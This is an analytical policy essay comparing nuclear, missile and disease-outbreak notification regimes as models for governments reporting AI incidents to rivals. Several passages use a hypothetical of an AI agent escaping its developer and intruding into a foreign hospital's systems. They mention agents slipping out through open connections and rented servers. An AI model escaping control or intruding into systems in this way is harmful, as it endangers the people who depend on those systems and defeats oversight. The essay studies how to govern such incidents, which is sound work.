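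The convention also doesn't define "radiological safety significance" with a number. During the drafting, Sweden's expert suggested that neighbouring countries could agree on exact trigger levels among themselves. In 1987, members of the European Community instead agreed to notify each other whenever they took widespread measures to protect their own public from radiation. This trigger is harder to dispute than "significance" because a government can't easily deny that it has evacuated a town. The same rule could work for AI. A government that ordered its hospitals or power companies to defend themselves against a runaway agent would have to tell its rival, which would cover many of the domestic incidents that a cross-border trigger leaves out.

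A channel for AI incidents would need a similar filter, because most documented incidents would not interest a duty officer in a rival capital. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that documented AI incidents worldwide rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024.

The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident. Article 11 allows a state to take a dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but it also lets each state opt out, and the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all did so when they signed. In the same collection as Moser's commentary, Norbert Pelzer argues that even after Chernobyl, governments would not have accepted strict international control of nuclear safety, only what he calls "incentive" conventions. His main example, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear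 Safety, requires its parties to report on their own safety measures and to meet at least every three years to review each other's reports. Pelzer admits that governments may gloss over problems in these reports. The 1986 convention does not even provide for such meetings, so no one routinely asks a government why it failed to report an accident.

### What the nuclear powers promised about weapons

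Many of the experts in Vienna wanted the convention to cover nuclear weapons too. The American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit mention of them on national security grounds, and he received new instructions only the day before the final meeting. The compromise became Article 3, which doesn't mention weapons but provides that states "may notify" others of accidents not covered by Article 1.

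The nuclear powers supplemented this with policy statements. The American expert told the meeting that his government would voluntarily report all accidents that had or might have effects across borders. China was prepared to report accidents caused by nuclear weapons, and the Soviet expert said the new article made such notices possible. According to the IAEA, Britain declared on signing that it would report accidents at military facilities or involving military equipment if they had cross-border effects. India was disappointed by the text but signed because of what it called a "solemn assurance" from the five nuclear-weapon states. Egypt also declared, according to the IAEA, that it interpreted the convention in light of the five states' promises.

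These promises covered only accidents with effects abroad, so a government could keep a contained weapons accident secret without breaking its word. France added that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information if releasing it might endanger national security.

An early test came within days, when an explosion in a missile tube on 3 October 1986 crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles north-east of Bermuda. Gorbachev informed President Reagan the next day and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch, and Tass announced the accident publicly. The submarine sank on 6 October. The Soviet government had about as strong a reason to notify as a government ever will. It could assure Washington that the crippled vessel off the American coast was not preparing to fire, and it gave away little by doing so because American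 forces were already watching the submarine. Gorbachev was also about to meet Reagan in Reykjavik.

### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down over the following days. Japan's regulator told the IAEA on the evening of the earthquake that it had declared an emergency at the plant. The Japanese government was not trying to hide the accident, and the tsunami was on live television.

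Other governments still complained that they were learning too little. The head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for more information. At that time the agency mainly passed on what Japan had confirmed, and Japan could confirm little because the instruments in the reactors had lost power. The American nuclear regulator wrongly came to believe that the pool holding spent fuel at reactor 4 had run dry. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres from the plant, while Japan had evacuated people within 20. The United States was a close ally with its own experts in Tokyo, yet when it lacked information it assumed something worse than the truth, and a rival would probably have done so more readily.

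The global network set up to detect nuclear tests picked up radioactive particles from the release at a station in Japan on 12 March, in eastern Russia on 14 March and on the west coast of the United States on 16 March. Within about two weeks, its stations found traces across the northern hemisphere. Governments could therefore check for themselves that most doses far from Japan would be tiny.

Japan gave poorer warning of an event that it controlled. On 4 April the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), began releasing thousands of tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea to make room for far more radioactive water. South Korea protested that nobody had consulted it, and the Japanese government later conceded that its warning to neighbouring countries had been inadequate. After the accident, the IAEA's members asked the agency to analyse future emergencies and say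 how they might develop, as well as relay messages.

### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

Around the start of October 2017, laboratories across Europe began to find ruthenium-106 in the air. A laboratory in Milan was among the first to alert an informal network of European scientists who compare such measurements. Ruthenium-106 forms in reactor fuel, but a reactor accident would have released many other radioactive substances with it. The laboratories found almost no others, which suggested that the ruthenium came from a plant that processes spent fuel or makes radioactive sources from it.

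The IAEA asked countries in the region whether they knew of an accident, and none reported one. In November the French radiation institute IRSN used wind records to place the most likely source between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service then published readings from the southern Urals, including one station where the level was nearly a thousand times that of the previous month. The region contains Mayak, a large nuclear fuel reprocessing plant owned by the state company Rosatom. Mayak and Rosatom denied that the plant was the source. A Russian commission suggested that the source was a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA knew of no such satellite. In 2019 some seventy scientists published an analysis of more than 1,300 measurements that again pointed to the southern Urals, and they described the release as a major undeclared accident. No government has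 ever issued a notification of the release.

Even if the scientists are right, Russia may not have broken the convention. The concentrations over western Europe were harmless, so Moscow could have argued that the release had no safety significance for another state. IRSN thought that an accident of this size in France would have required protective measures for people within a few kilometres of the site. Such measures could have triggered a notice under a rule like the European Community's, but Article 1 might not require notice of an accident that is serious only for people living near the plant.

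### The explosion at Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed at least five people at a Russian naval test range near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. The defence ministry announced that a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had exploded and that radiation was normal. Authorities in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, then removed the report from the city's website. Two days after the explosion Rosatom admitted that its staff had been working on an engine with an "isotope power source". Doctors in Arkhangelsk later told reporters that nobody had warned them that the casualties were contaminated.

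Foreign evidence was thinner than in 2017. The nuclear test monitoring network recorded sound and ground vibrations from the blast. Norway found a tiny amount of radioactive iodine near the Russian border but could not determine its source. Several of the network's radiation stations in Russia then stopped sending data, the first two days after the explosion. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary. In October, an American official told a United Nations committee that the explosion had followed a nuclear reaction that occurred while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

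Russia sent no notice under the convention. A reactor inside a missile is arguably a reactor "wherever located", but no one showed that the release mattered for safety in another country, so Article 1 probably did not apply. The promises of 1986 had the same limit, so they didn't help either. A notice would have drawn attention to a secret weapon and its failure. That kind of exposure makes a military reluctant to report an accident even when the rival already has a good idea of what happened.

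### Does detection make silence pointless?

Radioactive material is very hard to hide. Each isotope gives off radiation of particular energies, so laboratories can identify quantities far too small to hurt anyone. Scientists can tell from the mixture of isotopes what kind of installation they came from, and wind records help them trace the release to a region. For a large release, the chance that others will detect the event without being told (d in the break-even rule) is therefore close to 1, and a government that understands this has little to gain by hiding one.

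The Soviet Union still tried to hide the Chernobyl accident, and no government has admitted to releasing the ruthenium detected in 2017. Detection harms a silent government only if there are consequences, and Russia faced very few for its silence in 2017 and 2019. Detection also takes time. Sweden raised the alarm two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, by which time children should already have been given iodine. Instruments can expose a government's silence, but they are a poor substitute for notification in the first few hours.

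AI incidents are harder to detect. When a company loses control of an agent inside its own data centre, nothing crosses the border for other countries to pick up. If the agent breaks into a foreign network, it may leave without doing any damage, and the victim may never look for it. No government has an equivalent of Sweden's air filters for detecting stray agents. Cloud providers and security companies see a lot of suspicious traffic, but they serve their own customers and may not tell a foreign government what they find.

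Finding the source is also harder. Investigators can trace fallout using wind patterns, which nobody can fake, but an intruder can rent servers in a third country and rewrite the logs. The speed and style of an intrusion may show that an AI agent carried it out, and perhaps which model the agent used. If anyone can download that model, identifying it reveals little about who was running it.

The most important difference is that a rival cannot work out alone whether an AI incident was intended. Swedish scientists could tell from their filters that the radiation Robinson had attributed to a bomb came from a reactor, but no measurement of the hospital's computers would show whether someone in the other country meant the agent to go there. The nuclear argument against silence is therefore weaker for AI, even though the rival has a greater need to be notified.

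Governments could make it riskier to leave an accident unreported by improving detection. Article 8 of the convention is a modest precedent. It lets a country that has no nuclear activities, and that borders a nuclear country outside the convention, ask the IAEA to study setting up a radiation monitoring system. For AI, several countries could put decoy hospital and bank systems on the internet and compare what broke into them. This would catch agents that attack widely and at random. It would be less likely to catch an agent that went straight to a particular target, and it would not detect one that never left the systems of the company running it.

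### How operators share near misses

The 1986 convention does not cover near misses unless a release that could affect another country is likely, and outsiders usually cannot detect them. Yet much of the learning comes from near misses. On 24 September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, and confused operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water. They realised their mistake in time. Eighteen months later, the same sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted the core. Engineers had written memos about the Davis-Besse event, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island.

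The Soviet Union had missed warnings from its own reactors. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had shown weaknesses in the Chernobyl design, and tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 revealed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Secrecy within the Soviet Union kept this from the Chernobyl operators, the people best placed to avoid the danger, and they did not know it when they pressed the emergency shutdown button.

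Nuclear regulators began exchanging reports of such events in 1980 through a system run by the OECD's nuclear agency. In 1983 the IAEA extended the exchange to other countries, including those of the Soviet bloc. The two agencies now run it together as the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. A national coordinator, usually at the regulator, writes up an event, its causes and the lessons for other plants. Only approved users can read the full reports, but the agencies publish a digest every few years.

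After Chernobyl, the companies that run nuclear plants created their own system for sharing information. In May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall opened, operators from East and West met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It set up regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Tokyo and Moscow. Members report events to each other and send teams of engineers to inspect each other's plants for two or three weeks. The teams give their criticisms to the operator in confidence.

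Confidentiality let a Soviet plant manager show American engineers a control room without giving their government material for propaganda. It also let companies admit mistakes without inviting lawsuits or new rules. Plant operators had a strong common interest in preventing accidents, since an accident at any plant could turn voters everywhere against nuclear power. A power station in Ukraine also did not compete for customers with one in the US state of Georgia. The visitors were engineers from other plants, so they knew where to look for problems.

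WANO's confidentiality also kept criticism from people who might have acted on it. A town beside a badly run plant generally cannot read what WANO's inspectors thought of it, and the regulator may not see the full report either. Members also cannot share what an operator conceals from everyone. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified safety records for years, after an inquiry that began with a tip from an inspector who had worked for a contractor. Even when information is shared, others may not learn from it. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear power station in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. Other countries' regulators could read about the flood, but Fukushima still had emergency generators in basements when the tsunami struck in 2011. After that disaster, WANO's members agreed to more frequent inspections.

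AI developers might find it harder to copy WANO. American and Chinese laboratories compete directly, and a description of how an agent escaped may help a competitor build a better agent. But they too could all suffer from one company's disaster, and they could begin by sharing lessons that reveal little, such as how an outbound connection came to be open. A standing exchange could also give engineers on both sides someone to call when an incident is too small or too unclear for an official notice.

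Companies would also have to collect near misses first. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system that borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a powerful AI system, a company would write a "national security case" explaining why the system was safe. After release, it would have 24 hours to tell a government agency about any event it discovered that weakened a claim in the case. This would catch many near misses, because an event can weaken a safety claim without hurting anybody. But the proposal covers only systems already released to the public, so it would miss the test agent that broke into the hospital.

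## Other warnings between rivals, from missile launches to disease outbreaks

The nuclear powers kept their weapons out of the 1986 convention, but the United States and the Soviet Union had already accepted a duty to warn each other about accidents involving these weapons on 30 September 1971. They did so in a short agreement, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). This agreement comes closer than any other treaty to requiring a state to report an AI accident to its rival.

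### The duty of 1971

Under Article 2, each side must immediately tell the other about any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. Because the article covers "unexplained" incidents, a government can't wait to report one until it understands the cause. The threshold for notification depends partly on the risk of war, unlike the usual definitions of an AI incident.

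Article 3 requires each side to notify the other if its own missile warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, whenever this could create a risk of war. In less urgent cases, Article 5 allows either side to volunteer or request information. Under a similar rule for AI, the minister would tell the other government that a hospital had found an unknown agent in its records system. That government might know nothing about the agent, but it could then ask its own companies.

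There is very little public evidence that either side used these provisions. Gorbachev's 1986 message to Reagan about the submarine K-219 fits the purpose of Article 2. The record on false alarms is worse. On 9 November 1979, test data got into the American warning computers, which for several minutes showed a large Soviet attack. Moscow learned of this from the press, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent President Carter a worried message. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet system mistakenly showed five American missiles on their way. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, credit one colonel, Stanislav Petrov, with deciding not to escalate the alert. Americans learned of the false alarm only after the Cold War.

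Either government could argue that its false alarm had never created a real risk of war, because the agreement leaves that judgement to the state with the faulty system. Each also had a strong reason to keep quiet. Reporting the false alarm would have shown the rival that the warning system could fail, and perhaps how, and the rival was unlikely to find out on its own, at least in 1983.

### A line that carries routine messages

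In the early 1980s a working group led by the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres in Washington and Moscow that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The senators also wanted the centres to handle nuclear terrorism and discussions of military doctrine. On 15 September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers with a narrower role. The centres mainly pass on notices that other agreements require, such as advance notice of a missile test. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping the centres to nuclear matters.

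The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. American staff translate each message as it arrives and send it to the agencies that need it. Most messages follow a set format and the treaty authorises them in advance, so staff don't need a minister's permission to send them. Staff at both centres also test the line together every two hours.

The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. It now has more than 50 other partners, and yearly figures from Gottemoeller and Zhukov add up to about 33,000 messages sent and received between 2017 and 2022. Traffic under New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, rose in 2022 even though Russia invaded Ukraine that February. The United States sent 1,182 treaty notices that year and received 891, up from 1,027 and 677 in 2021. Russia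 suspended the treaty in February 2023, but the United States kept sending notices until June, hoping Russia would return to it. Both sides said they would continue to announce ballistic missile launches.

Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, and Zhukov admit that message counts don't show that the centres have reduced the risk of war. Their best evidence is a single unplanned message sent after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States had raised the alert level of its forces, and the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert and say it was "not directed at Russia".

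This case resembles the example of the blackout at home, but the message revealed almost nothing, because the attacks were on television and Russia watches American forces closely. The message may not have changed much either. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, later recalled that when she spoke to President Putin that day, he already knew about the alert and told her that Russian forces were standing down. Relations were also fairly good. The message was still worth sending, because it took only a few minutes and the Americans could not be sure what Russian commanders were thinking.

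The centres have handled cyber incidents since June 2013, when the two presidents announced a pact on real-time communication about them. The pact was the first of its kind, according to Security Magazine's *U.S., Russia Sign Pact to Foster Cyber Security Communication* (2013). Only 26 of the roughly 33,000 messages were about cyber incidents, and that figure includes messages to other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both countries belong.

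All the known uses of these channels have been complaints. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the line to warn Russia against interfering in the American presidential election. The OSCE members' procedure was first used after the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, which the United States blamed on Russian intelligence. There is no public example of a government using the line to admit that its own software had spread out of control. One occasion for such an admission came in June 2017, when the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including a Russian oil company, and caused damage that the United States put at $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which may not have meant the program to spread so far. Russia denied any involvement, and it could hardly have reported that the program had spread too far without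 admitting that it had attacked Ukraine.

### A rocket that Norway had announced

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine. A lone missile could have begun a larger attack by setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to blind Russian radars. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that he and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike.

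Norway had announced the launch to the Russian foreign ministry weeks earlier, following the established procedure. The notice never reached the defence ministry or the radar crews, and nobody has publicly explained why.

The radar, not the notice, reassured Yeltsin and ended the alarm. Within minutes, the radar crews could tell that the rocket was heading north, away from Russia, and that no other missiles were following it. Russia and the West were also not in a crisis at the time. Some specialists on Russian forces think that popular accounts exaggerate the danger and that the warning system worked as designed.

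Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would probably have reached the right people if Norway and Russia had sent it through the Russian risk reduction centre. This is plausible because the centre was inside the defence ministry. An AI notice, such as a warning about the hospital intrusion, would have to go further, from a foreign ministry to the hospital's defenders and, at the same time, to any general considering a response. The defenders may work for a private company that has never dealt with the foreign ministry.

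### A missile that India did not report

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that crossed into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the border. It damaged some property but killed nobody, and Pakistan's military said it was unarmed.

Pakistan had tracked the missile on radar. India said nothing to Pakistan that night, although senior officers from the two countries regularly spoke on a hotline. The next day a Pakistani military spokesman described the flight at a press conference and asked India to explain. On 11 March, two days after the launch, India's defence ministry said in a short statement that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing, which it called deeply regrettable.

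India had probably not broken any agreement. In 2005 it and Pakistan had agreed to announce tests of ballistic missiles, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile, and this launch was not a test. A separate 2007 agreement requires each country to report accidents relating to nuclear weapons, but India treats the BrahMos as a conventional weapon. Negotiators had listed the events they feared, and neither agreement included this kind of accident. A list of AI incidents could easily have a similar gap.

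Even without hearing from India, Pakistan had several reasons to suspect a mistake. The missile was unarmed, hit nothing of value and was not followed by others, so it made little sense as an attack. The two armies had also largely kept to a ceasefire in Kashmir since February 2021. According to press reports citing unnamed officials, Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch looked wrong. Prime Minister Imran Khan said Pakistan could have responded but had shown restraint. An unexplained missile would have been far more dangerous in February 2019, when the two air forces were bombing each other's territory.

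India's explanation came too late to do much good. Pakistan had already publicly shown the missile's path, so admitting the accident revealed little that an attacker would have wanted to hide. Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry, which India did not accept. In August the Indian air force dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures. Pakistan called this inadequate and repeated its request.

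India also suffered little for its silence. Pakistan protested, and some foreign experts questioned how safely India kept its missiles, but there were no sanctions and no lasting crisis. Under the break-even rule in the discussion of revelation costs, an immediate call would have been the better choice, because Pakistan was certain to notice a missile landing on its territory. Either Indian officials thought the chance of retaliation was low, or they spent the first hours working out what had happened and who could authorise a call. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and if it is right, a pre-authorised message would be more useful than another promise to communicate.

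### Why Beijing does not always answer

American officials have tried to give China this sort of explanation but failed to get through. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said it had used faulty maps and meant to hit another building. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, who did not take his call for a week. Karson and Koh report that calls on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered both then and after the collision off Hainan in April 2001.

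China left the defence line unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Karson and Koh note that China never formally suspended the line but cancelled several related military dialogues, which made the line useless in practice. After China refused the American call about the balloon in February 2023, its defence ministry said that by shooting the balloon down the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a call.

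Refusing a call sends a signal because the other side wants to talk. Answering would suggest that relations were normal, while refusing shows anger without military action. It also denies the refusing side information, which makes its anger more believable. In 1999 an early call would have let Clinton explain and apologise, but Jiang might have looked weak for listening while Chinese crowds were attacking the American embassy in Beijing.

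Chinese officials also object to crisis lines on principle. They have compared them to seat belts for a driver who is speeding, and would rather American ships and aircraft stayed further away. China's decision-making adds to the delay. An officer who picks up the telephone may have no authority to say anything until the party leadership has met, so answering promptly could endanger his career more than staying silent. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as unaccustomed to routine communications without constant supervision from above.

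*U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025), an article in the American military magazine The Watch, reports that the US and Chinese defence ministers agreed in November 2025 to set up new military channels. The magazine blames Beijing for most of the earlier difficulty in communicating. It also notes that the two militaries had kept some contact, including a video call between commanders in September 2024 and talks on safety at sea in April 2025.

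China can send routine notices when it sees a benefit. It exchanges data about border forces with Russia and Central Asian neighbours under agreements from the 1990s, and it has an agreement with Russia on announcing missile launches. In September 2024 it notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. These examples suggest that Beijing is more reluctant to talk during a crisis than to send written notices.

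That difference helps a notification channel, because a written notice arrives even if nobody replies, while a telephone call fails if one side won't pick up. The minister could refuse to speak to the other government and still have her staff check the server addresses in its notice. She could also use the notice to decide how long to keep refusing. But the sender would not learn whether anyone had read it, and a government that wanted to show displeasure could stop sending its own notices.

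### The price of reporting an outbreak

Because disease outbreaks are common and states often suffer for reporting them, researchers have been able to measure how governments respond. Missile accidents are too rare to study statistically.

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization's (WHO) members revised in 2005, require a government to assess a public health event within 48 hours and, if it is serious, to report it to the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. In return, other states are meant to avoid unnecessary restrictions on trade and travel. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this bargain back to the first international conference on cholera, in 1851.

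SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, was the main reason governments finished the revision. The outbreak began in southern China on 16 November 2002, but China's health ministry did not report it to the WHO until 11 February 2003, 87 days later. A sick doctor then carried the disease to Hong Kong. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak*, SARS reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy between $30 billion and $100 billion.

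The WHO had picked up signs of trouble much earlier. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) describes how a system that scans news websites alerted it on 27 November 2002. China dismissed the WHO's first request for information, and the rules at the time did not let the WHO warn other members without the consent of the country concerned. The revised regulations let it do so if the danger is serious enough.

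Other states have been less reliable in keeping their side of the bargain, which is to avoid needless trade and travel barriers when a country reports an outbreak. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food. Peru lost about $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost work. During the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, 47 states imposed barriers against the WHO's advice. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop 2016) argues that their leaders wanted to protect themselves from criticism at home. About a quarter of states also imposed barriers against the WHO's advice during the Ebola outbreak of 2014. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2017) adds that formally declaring an emergency may itself provoke barriers if states face no consequences for ignoring the accompanying advice.

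In the most recent large example, South Africa reported a new variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, as the rules require. The WHO soon named it Omicron. Within two days Britain had stopped flights from six countries in southern Africa, and the European Union, the United States and dozens of others followed with their own bans. Some of the countries covered by the bans had not yet found a case. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at detecting variants. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain and the United States lifted their bans in December, by which time Omicron was spreading quickly in both.

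#### Do governments report less when it costs them more?

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) uses reports of meningitis from 54 African countries to study how incentives affect whether governments report outbreaks. After an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca in 1987, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, which many of them could not afford. It reportedly focused on travellers from countries known to have the disease, so a government that reported meningitis made the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. After a large epidemic in 1996, the WHO gave governments a reason to report by supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an outbreak.

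Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether each country reported any meningitis cases in each year from 1980 to 2002, and measured how this changed from one year to the next. For comparison, they used reports of measles, which neither policy affected. Under the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend, or nearly three countries. Under the vaccine scheme, it rose by about 6 points a year. Measles reporting showed no significant change in either period. With measles as the baseline, the estimated fall shrank to 3.4 points and was statistically weaker, but the estimated rise was still 6.6 points.

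Most of the countries that stopped reporting lay outside the "meningitis belt", the part of Africa with a long history of epidemics. Countries inside the belt gained little by hiding cases because they could not plausibly claim to have none, whereas a country outside it could report nothing and be believed. The break-even rule predicts this pattern.

Laxminarayan and colleagues point out several of the study's limits. They could not observe how many outbreaks happened, so a year without reports may have been a year without meningitis. The WHO also standardised its reporting method when it introduced the vaccine scheme, which could explain part of the rise. They reply that a better method should have helped most inside the belt, but the rise was larger outside it. They also found a larger fall in countries with Muslim populations, as expected if the pilgrimage mattered, but this comparison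 is weak because the other group had only six countries. The evidence is stronger for the reward than for the punishment.

In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) studied how late governments reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014. Delay is usually attributed to poor countries lacking the laboratories to notice an outbreak. Worsnop found evidence that unwillingness to report also causes delay, and concluded that building laboratories may not be enough unless governments also have less to lose by reporting. A passage quoted in BASIS Independent's *Week 11* (2025), a student's research blog, links longer delays to greater exposure to trade and to stronger political opposition at home. These are associations, and countries that trade a lot may differ from others in many other ways, but both fit the view that governments delay when they have more to lose.

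#### What happens when someone else can publish

Ge studied whether the WHO's new power to publish without consent made governments more candid. In Ge's model, powerful states choose how strong a ban to impose on a country with an outbreak:

b = (μ − α) / λ, or zero if α is greater than μ.

Here μ is the probability other states assign to the outbreak being severe, α is how closely the country is tied to them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is how costly bans are to impose. With μ at 0.8 and λ at 1, an isolated country with an α of 0.2 faces a ban of 0.6. A country with an α of 0.9 faces none, because a ban would also hurt the states imposing it. That country also receives more aid, so it reports willingly. The isolated country hides its outbreak unless it expects the WHO to publish the news anyway, in which case it may as well report.

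The model therefore predicts that the reform increased reporting mainly by isolated countries. Ge compared the number of reports in the WHO's outbreak bulletin before and after the reform and found an increase for countries politically distant from the United States and its allies, but not for countries distant from China or Russia. The measure is imperfect because the WHO writes the bulletin and decides what to include. More reports about a country could mean that its government had become more open or that the WHO had become bolder.

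Ge and Worsnop seem to disagree about trade. In Ge's model, close ties protect a country from bans, while in Worsnop's data, countries more exposed to trade tend to report later. They may be measuring different things, since Ge's result depends on political alignment and a country can sell a lot to states that distrust it. The United States and China each have a lot of trade to lose, and neither can count on the other's goodwill, so both studies suggest they would be slow to report to each other. No organisation has the power to publish news of an AI incident over their objections.

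### Four differences that matter

The table compares the cases by who detects the event, who takes the blame, how often the line is in use, and what happens to a government that reports.

| Case | Who detects it | Who takes the blame | Routine use of the line | Penalty for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident or false alarm under the 1971 agreement | Often only the state where it happens | That state | Little beyond tests | Unknown, because reports are so rare |
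| Notices through the risk reduction centres | Usually both sides | Usually nobody, since most events are planned | Thousands of messages a year | None |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Russian radar | Mainly the officials who lost the notice | Occasional | None |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Pakistani radar | India | Regular calls, but none that night | India reported too late to tell |
| US–China crises, 1999 to 2023 | Both sides | Each blames the other | Little | The caller may get no answer |
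| Disease outbreaks | Local doctors, then outsiders | Often the first country to report | Constant | Often bans on trade and travel |

Routine use keeps a line working, as it did for the American and Russian centres after the invasion of Ukraine, but it does not make a government report its own mistakes. India stayed silent about its mistake even though it spoke regularly with Pakistan. The American and Russian centres have handled tens of thousands of notices about planned events, but there is no publicly known case of either side using them to admit a cyber accident. A busy AI channel could likewise carry many announcements of tests and no reports of accidents.

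A state may also fail to report an event that its rival can detect, but detection can prevent a disaster when no report arrives. Radar let Russian and Pakistani officers see where a missile was going and that no more were coming. The minister has nothing like radar, so she would depend on the notice more than Yeltsin or Khan did.

AI incidents are most like disease outbreaks in who knows first and who gets blamed. A few engineers know about an AI incident before anyone else, as a few doctors do with an outbreak. The country with the best monitoring will probably find the most incidents. If its rival responded by banning its AI products or demanding new restrictions on its companies, that country would look more dangerous than one that never checked, and it would have less reason to report incidents or look for them. Laxminarayan and colleagues similarly argue that a country with little incentive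 to report disease outbreaks will not run effective surveillance.

The vaccine scheme suggests that a reward might work better than a promise not to punish, because a government can check that it has received vaccine but cannot be sure that its neighbours will keep their borders open. Rivals could offer each other a similar reward for reporting AI incidents. A government that reported a runaway agent might get help it needed to shut down the rented servers the agent was using on the rival's territory. As with the vaccine, the government would have to describe the problem before anyone could help, and an intelligence service running a real attack would have no use for the offer.

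## Experiments and war games on accidents and retaliation

Researchers can change one detail of an invented crisis and see whether the response changes, which they cannot do with a real accident. In a survey experiment, randomly chosen groups read slightly different versions of a story, and the researchers compare their answers. In a war game or table-top exercise, people play officials who have to agree on a response. These exercises reveal more about how people reason, but usually have too few groups for firm comparisons. None of the studies described here varied whether the state at fault sent a notice, so their evidence about notification is indirect.

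### Is a machine's mistake harder to forgive?

*Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments on American national security experts. One described an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. Respondents thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon used AI than if only human operators had been at fault.

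Both versions of the story described an accident, so suspicion of an attack was probably not why some respondents favoured retaliation. This is a problem for notification, because the minister might fully believe that the intrusion into the hospital was a test gone wrong and still want to punish the government that let a company run the test. Reassuring her that it was an accident may do little to reduce her anger at the carelessness.

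The finding is consistent with *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a review of research on how people and machines interact, which reports that people judge machines more harshly than they judge humans for errors and harm. One possible reason is that faulty software, unlike a tired sailor, may repeat its mistake wherever it runs. If so, saying in the notice that the company has stopped the agent should help. But people may also be angry that somebody deliberately chose to trust a machine with the task, and a notice would only confirm that.

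Sending a notice can still be wise even if people judge machines more harshly. Under the break-even rule, a government should notify if the chance that its rival will detect the event exceeds r_n/r_s + K/(r_s·L), which came to 0.375 with the invented values. Suppose people are 50% more likely to retaliate over a machine's mistake, whether or not the sender explains it. Then r_s rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and r_n from 0.1 to 0.15, and the threshold falls to about 0.33. Notifying becomes slightly more attractive because silence has become more dangerous. But if the rival learns only from the notice that a machine was at fault, r_n alone rises. If it rises to 0.2, the threshold becomes 0.625, and the government would do better to stay silent about the blackout. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg told their respondents the cause, so their experiment cannot show which case is more realistic.

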